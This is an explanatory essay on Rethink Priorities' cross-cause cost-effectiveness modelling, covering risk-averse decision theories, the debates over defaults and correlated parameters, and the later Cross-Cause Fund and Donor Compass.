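Duffy ran both studies in her own code with her own inputs, so her scores did not come from the CCM. The web tool displays the ordinary average next to several alternatives, including weightings for difference-making risk aversion. These weightings suit the tool's design because each run records the change a project makes, which is what DMREU and WLU require. REU also requires information about the rest of the world, including animal suffering that the project does not affect.

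One user recorded the model's default results in DALYs averted per $1,000. The chicken campaign averaged 719, the GiveWell bar was 21, and the misalignment megaproject averaged 154. Under the alternative weightings, the chicken campaign ranged from 221 to 717, the GiveWell bar from 16 to 21, and the megaproject from −56 to 154. The megaproject's average is about a tenth of the 1,611 that Grilo got, possibly because the defaults had changed. Still, as in Duffy's studies, work on chickens loses value but stays ahead, while the AI project can fall below zero.

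The tool can also leave out the most extreme results. In the same record, the megaproject's average fell from 154 to 27 when it covered only the middle 99.9% of outcomes, and to zero when it covered only the middle 99%, so a donor who ignores anything less likely than 1 in 100 would see no value in the project.

### Objections to cautious giving

Economists usually attribute risk aversion to diminishing returns. As Michael St Jules explains in *Better difference-making views* (2024), someone who is risk-averse about money prefers a certain $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. On this account, the second $50 adds less to the person's life than the first. *Donating to high risk high reward charities* argues that diminishing returns give no reason for caution in charity. A third doughnut is worth less to someone who has just eaten two, but the thousandth person a grant saves has as much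 to gain as the first.

This is a good argument against carrying over habits from personal finance. It does not refute REU or WLU, whose defenders treat risk aversion as an attitude to gambles, separate from how much each outcome is worth. WLU is also mathematically closer to the economist's method than it seems. A utility function with diminishing returns, u(v), can be written as w·v, with w = u(v)/v wherever v is not zero. The economist's average is then E[w·v], and WLU also divides by E[w].

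Buchak defends caution more directly, arguing that people who choose on behalf of others whose attitudes to risk they do not know should avoid risk by default. Critics reply that nobody has found a satisfactory way to combine different people's risk attitudes when the choice affects who will exist. That gap is serious here because preventing extinction determines whether future people exist at all.

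A second difficulty is that REU violates a principle called betweenness. If someone ranks two options equally, a coin toss between them should rank equally too. At the moderate level, saving 10 people for certain and a 5% chance of saving 1,000 both have an REU of 10. Toss a fair coin to choose between them, and the REU is

r(0.525) × 10 + r(0.025) × 990 ≈ 7.1

So a person who does not mind which option they get would give up almost three lives' worth of value to avoid having the choice made by a coin flip. Clatterbuck acknowledged that weighting probabilities causes problems and pointed to WLU as an alternative. WLU satisfies betweenness but not homotheticity, which requires that two equally good options stay equally good when each is mixed with the same chance of the worst possible outcome.

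Difference-making views have a worse problem, because they can rank inaction above acting even when acting improves the world's prospects. Suppose the world, left alone, has an even chance of being worth 0 or 10. A project would turn the 0 into 11 and the 10 into 0, so the world would have an even chance of being worth 0 or 11. The project stochastically dominates inaction, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. But the difference it makes is an even chance of +11 or −10, and its DMREU at the moderate level is −10 + 0.345 × 21, or about −2.8. Doing nothing scores 0, so the donor would reject the project to avoid causing the possible loss.

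*On the desire to make a difference* argues that a common rationale for preferring poverty relief to existential-risk work is flawed because it depends on how donors think about their own contribution, and so is "not a matter of pure benevolence". The paper makes the same point about splitting donations. If two charities each have an independent 50% chance of success, a donor who gives to both has a 75% chance of achieving something, which may matter more to the donor than to the people in need.

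Donors can, however, be averse to bad states of the world, or to unknown probabilities, without caring who causes the outcome. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* examines such donors, who want only to bring about the best gamble. It asks how their attitudes should affect both splitting donations and the choice between a reliable health programme and a tiny reduction in the risk of nuclear annihilation. By 2024 Clatterbuck had become less drawn to difference-making aversion and more averse to ambiguity, because so many of the high estimates depended on exact values for quantities she had no information about. This change matters for work on AI risk because a dependable project that fails under DMREU can do well under EDM.

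Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford, writing for Rethink Priorities, concluded that no theory has a decisive advantage. Maximizing expected value implies spending everything on bizarre long shots, such as improving the welfare of protons. Rounding very small probabilities down to zero avoids this, but then a tiny change in a probability near the cutoff can turn a worthless option into one that outweighs all others. REU and WLU each violate a plausible principle, and neither completely rules out the long shots. Davis and Wildeford thought a person might need to be more than 90% confident in one theory, or in a group of theories that agree, before ignoring the others.

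Rethink Priorities therefore decided to keep calculating expected value, alongside REU and WLU, and to look for options that do well under all of them, as cage-free campaigns do. The method is inconclusive for the long risky project, which is the best option in one column of Duffy's table and the worst in another. For such cases, Davis and Wildeford suggested dividing resources among the reasonable approaches. They planned to settle the details through structured deliberation, perhaps with expert panels, but had not yet chosen a procedure. When Rethink Priorities later launched a fund that gives across causes, it still modelled risk attitudes as one of the uncertainties.

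## Whether the comparison across causes holds, and what followed

The CCM can rank causes only if it measures their benefits the same way. By default, it counts up to 1,000 years of benefits from a project that averts extinction, but only the direct effects of health and animal projects. One commenter on Rethink Priorities' overview pointed out that cash transfers also stimulate the local economy, perhaps by $2.50 for every dollar given, and might raise its growth rate. The commenter asked what $1,000 given to a health charity would do over 20 to 50 years.

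Shiller replied that the team had counted the kind of value people traditionally ascribe to each cause. Health programmes also affect animals, and animal campaigns might lead people to care about more kinds of beings. But modelling each side effect would add uncertainty, and the choice of which to include could decide the result. He added that users can already represent some lasting effects, for example by changing how long a cage-free policy holds or what share of companies keep their promises.

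This is a good reason not to model every side effect, but leaving one out sets it to zero. Leaving out local growth hardly matters, because even if growth tripled the value of cash transfers, they would avert about 6 DALYs per $1,000, compared with 714 for the default chicken campaign.

An effect on extinction risk would matter a great deal. With 10 trillion years of life at stake before the default cutoff, a programme at the GiveWell bar would do as much through this effect as it does directly if each $1,000 changed the probability of extinction by

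21 / 10 trillion ≈ 2 in a trillion

That is 0.02 basis points per $1 billion, between a fiftieth and a two-hundredth of what the default misalignment megaproject achieves.

Nobody knows whether health programmes have an effect that large, or whether it would raise or lower the risk. Grilo thought such an effect possible, since anything that changes economic growth might also change the risk from AI. He also cited Carl Shulman's calculation about saving a child 10,000 years ago, when only about 7 million people were alive. Shulman estimated that one more person might have advanced history enough to add 14,000 life-years at today's population, 700 times the years the child would have gained. The commenter calebp expected such effects to be negligible for most present-day programmes unless someone could name a mechanism. Greenblatt agreed that merely speeding up progress does little, because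 it doesn't change the risks that people create, and a year's delay loses only about a ten-billionth of the future's value.

Shiller's reply therefore explains the omission but does not make the scores comparable. The mismatch also grows with the time horizon because, as Grilo noted, moving the cutoff beyond 3023 raises only the scores for existential-risk work. Shiller also acknowledged a gap in the existential-risk scores themselves, which is that the tool cannot represent projects that lower risk now and raise it later, as a pause in AI development may do.

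The objection came up again in August 2024, when Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues took questions about their work at Rethink Priorities. A commenter named Deborah called the CCM inadequate because causes interact, giving the example that reducing inequality also reduces carbon emissions. The team answered that users can add such benefits to a project's inputs. This requires knowing the direction of the effect, however. Abebe Hailemariam, Ratbek Dzhumashev and Muhammad Shahbaz, whose 2020 study Deborah cited, found that emissions rise with the income share of the richest tenth but fall as the Gini index, a broader measure of inequality, goes up.

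### Shared facts and linked parameters

The commenter EdoArad understood the tool to draw every variable separately for each intervention, including facts that two interventions share. For example, suppose chickens have an 80% chance of being sentient, and chicken campaign A does 10% more good per dollar than chicken campaign B. If chickens are sentient, A is better, and if they aren't, both campaigns are worthless. But if the tool draws sentience separately for each campaign, B beats A in 16% of comparisons, because chickens count as sentient for B but not for A.

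Separate draws still give correct averages and correct risk-weighted scores for each project on its own. But they understate how certain A's lead is, as EdoArad said, and they mislead anyone who combines projects. A donor who gives to both campaigns has a 20% chance of achieving nothing, while separate draws put that chance at 4%. Covarrubias replied that the tool used to store draws for reuse, which was meant to fix this, and that the aim was for results not to vary much between runs. But stable results would not solve the problem, which lies in how the tool pairs the draws.

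Links between the parameters of a single project do more damage, since they change the average itself. Let s be +1 if a decisive project averts extinction and −1 if it causes it, and let V be the value of the future at stake. Then

E[sV] = E[s] × E[V] + Cov(s, V)

The last term, the covariance, is negative if projects tend to backfire when the future is most valuable. Independent draws make it zero, so the tool would leave out the link between backfire and fast space settlement that Rethink Priorities warned about.

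A link between the speed of settlement and the chance that a project backfires could be almost impossible to notice. For example, settlement might be fast in only 1% of possible futures, but those futures might contain practically all the value. If projects backfire 60% of the time in those futures and 30% of the time in the rest, the overall rate is 30.3%, and no amount of data on that rate would reveal that the expected value is negative.

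Rethink Priorities had no specific evidence for this link, and thought that without a particular correlation to model, assuming independence "may be the best we've got". But a commenter proposed specific correlations for research projects. A large improvement is easier to detect than a small one, so the size of the benefit and the chance of finding it should rise together, and drawing them independently would undervalue the research. Shiller agreed that users had to adjust the results for what the tool leaves out.

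Even a model with all the right links would need an exact distribution for every parameter. In the 2024 session, one questioner cited the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who argues that no compelling decision theory both respects how deeply uncertain we are about the far future and supports effective altruism's usual priorities. The questioner concluded that donors should fund projects at random. Clatterbuck and colleagues admitted that they could not say where Mogensen goes wrong. They expected someone to find a less radical answer, and until then they thought doubtful calculations were better than none.

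### Defaults and reception

calebp also thought the team underrated how many people would simply adopt its default values, particularly the people it most wanted to influence. Shiller called this fair and admitted that the team had never agreed on the authoritative numbers it had planned. He told another commenter that the process behind the defaults "wasn't always principled or systematic".

The comments support calebp's point. Grilo posted the default results as a ranked list and warned that they were not resilient. A small project on AI misuse came first at 269,000 DALYs per $1,000, more than 150 times the score of the small misalignment project. Rethink Priorities also drew lessons from its own settings, including that the best animal projects have a much higher expected value than the leading health charities. When a commenter said this was no surprise, Shiller agreed that it was expected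 given the organisation's moral weights for animals, which means the lesson largely restates one of the model's inputs.

calebp suggested commissioning default values from researchers who could explain them. Shiller's idea was to let users switch between several sets of defaults that reflect different views in the community. This would at least show a casual user that the ranking depends on whose numbers go in.

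Readers still received the CCM warmly. A curator of the Effective Altruism Forum, where the overview appeared, featured the post and praised its ambition. Another reader wrote that a community that claims to be neutral between causes should attempt such comparisons more often. calebp had never seen a unified model like it, and thought it could help new funders who are free to give to any cause. calebp had built private models of parts of the problem but did not like to publish them, because readers would need so much context to interpret them. These readers valued the CCM partly because it was public.

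Jack, who writes the blog The Ethical Economist, reviewed the whole series in *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*. He favoured maximizing expected value and mainly wanted to know whether that still puts existential risk first. He thought it does so overwhelmingly only if value grows fast, the danger is confined to a few periods, and a project's effects last. He found reasons in the series to doubt the last two conditions. David Rhys Bernard had listed 18 contestable premises behind one version of the "time of perils" idea, and Muñoz Morán thought an intervention's effects were unlikely to last more than 50 years.

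Jack's main complaint, like Grilo's about the CCM, was that the series treated existential risk as if it were all extinction risk. Protection from extinction fades over time, but other events may permanently set the future's course, such as the first development of human-level AI or the creation of sentient machines. A project that influences such an event might have the lasting effect that the series did not find elsewhere. Muñoz Morán welcomed the search for such projects. Jack said he would keep recommending existential-risk work, though "with a bit more trepidation".

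### Who used it

Rethink Priorities planned to use the CCM to assess its own possible research projects. When Grilo asked which other organisations were using it, Shiller said some had examined it closely and discussed its implications with the team, but he could not name them. In August 2024, Clatterbuck and colleagues reported that responses ranged from enthusiasm to concrete changes in people's decisions, but they also kept the details private. Several people at Open Philanthropy, a large funder in effective altruism, had reviewed the team's work positively, but the team would not comment on the funder's internal decisions. These accounts suggest that the CCM had some influence, but they include no example of a grant that it changed.

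One member of the team said that using the CCM had convinced them that the direction of the future matters more than whether humanity survives, and that AI policy work outside safety probably does more good than preventing extinction. The CCM does not model changes in that direction, so it cannot have calculated this. Using it may have helped by making clear how much of the value of preventing extinction depends on what kind of future people survive into.

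### The tools of 2024

In 2024 the team released two more tools. The CCM estimates the value of spending a little more on a project now, but a funder with a large budget also needs to know how quickly returns fall. The Portfolio Builder deals with this by letting users set cost curves, along with a decision theory. The Moral Parliament Tool lets users divide their confidence among moral views and choose a method for reaching a joint decision.

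That choice mattered a great deal. Suppose an AI project scores 1,000 and an animal project scores 1 under a view held with 60% confidence, while they score 0 and 10 under a view held with the other 40%. Averaging the scores gives 600 for AI and 4.6 for animals, so AI gets the whole budget. If the budget is instead divided in proportion to confidence in each view, and each share goes to the project that scores higher under that view, animals get 40%. One team member thought the right method depends on what kind of community people want to be. Another found that even modest risk aversion moved most of the money to animals, although the inputs were fairly favorable to existential-risk work.

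### The Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities began using a model of this kind to allocate money. Its Cross-Cause Fund divides donations among established funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities released Donor Compass alongside the fund, a quiz that recommends a split based on the user's beliefs.

Both run on the same model, which first simulates what each fund achieves in its natural units, such as years of chicken suffering averted. The model then converts these effects into scores using a set of "worldviews", each with its own moral weights, attitude to risk, and weights for six periods of the future, the last starting 500 years from now. It allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, and lowers each fund's cost-effectiveness as that fund receives more money.

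Some worldviews are neutral about risk, while others penalize a chance of having no effect or of doing harm. The current version, described in Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, adds "skeptical profiles" that discount the most extreme results. One gives less weight to estimates above the 97.5th percentile. If a fund did good in only 1 simulation out of 100, this profile would discount every success. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the threshold is a judgment call and that a different one would have changed the results.

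The model settles disagreements between worldviews by giving each a credence, or degree of belief, and averaging the allocations that several methods produce. At launch there were 14 worldviews and nine methods, and the current version uses six. Five of the original worldviews, which together held 30% of the credence, ignored everything more than 100 years away. Duffy explained that this keeps the distant future from dominating the results, which tends to happen whenever it gets a weight meaningfully above zero.

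AI also affects the value of work on other causes, since it could make today's health and animal programmes pointless or much more effective. The launch version cut the cost-effectiveness of all work outside AI by 40%. Davis said he based this figure on informal conversations with several people, some of them at AI labs, and his own judgment. The current version has a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above 1 if AI is likely to help, and it models the risk of extinction separately.

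The first allocation gave 46% to animal welfare. A commenter, Chris, doubted that this made sense given the progress of AI. Davis answered that even a 90% cut would not move much more money to AI, and would reduce the total for catastrophic risks, because the cut also applied to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons. Under a worldview in which AI work has negative value because it might backfire, that work gets no money, however little the alternatives achieve. Davis's answer means that errors in the 40% figure would not change the allocation much, but also that the choice of worldviews affected the split more than the forecast about AI did.

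For catastrophic risks, the model largely assumes a time of perils. Duffy conceded that the future might not follow that course. The team adopted the assumption because it makes the calculation manageable and because many people who work on these risks accept it. The choice is still awkward because Rethink Priorities' own series had listed 18 reasons to question the assumption, though it matters less under the worldviews that ignore the distant future.

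The fund continues the CCM's approach of simulating effects, applying moral weights to animals and adjusting for risk, but there is no clear sign that it reuses the tool itself. Rethink Priorities credits its earlier cross-cause research in general, but the fund's methodology describes a separate calculation and does not mention the CCM. It is also unclear whether anyone still maintains the CCM. In 2023 the team promised larger samples and the release of the source code. Rethink Priorities now records corrections and improvements in a public log for the fund and Donor Compass, so active development has probably moved to those projects.

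Several of the old objections came up again. Grilo pointed out that Donor Compass has no option between giving animals no weight and giving a shrimp 0.1% of a human's weight, although weighting by neuron count would give a shrimp about a millionth. Davis referred him to the advanced mode, which accepts other values. As with the CCM, users who take the simple route get the range that the team considers reasonable.

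Grilo also revived the objection about side effects. Cage-free campaigns change how much feed hens eat, which changes how much land farmers use and how many ants and termites live in its soil. He estimated that the effect on these insects could be much larger than the effect on the hens, though he did not know whether it was good or bad. Duffy declined to speculate without a framework that treats side effects equally across all interventions. Grilo replied that the model already includes effects 500 years away, which are also very uncertain. She answered that researchers have methods for modelling extinction risk and broadly agree that reducing it is good, while nobody knows even whether the effect on soil animals is good or bad. That difference is real, but it concerns which effects people have studied and is little evidence of which are large.

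Nick Laing, another commenter, worried about bias among the researchers, since a model like this might involve hundreds of subjective decisions. By his count, half the team had been strong advocates for animal welfare and none had a special interest in global health. Davis disputed the count, noting that the project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had started out in global health research. He said that no organisation in effective altruism was unbiased on this question, which was why his own published its assumptions, and he asked for criticism of specific inputs. Publishing the assumptions makes a single bad number easier to find, but it helps less against a slight bias repeated over hundreds of defensible choices. Davis also wished that other groups would build such models so that people could compare the results.
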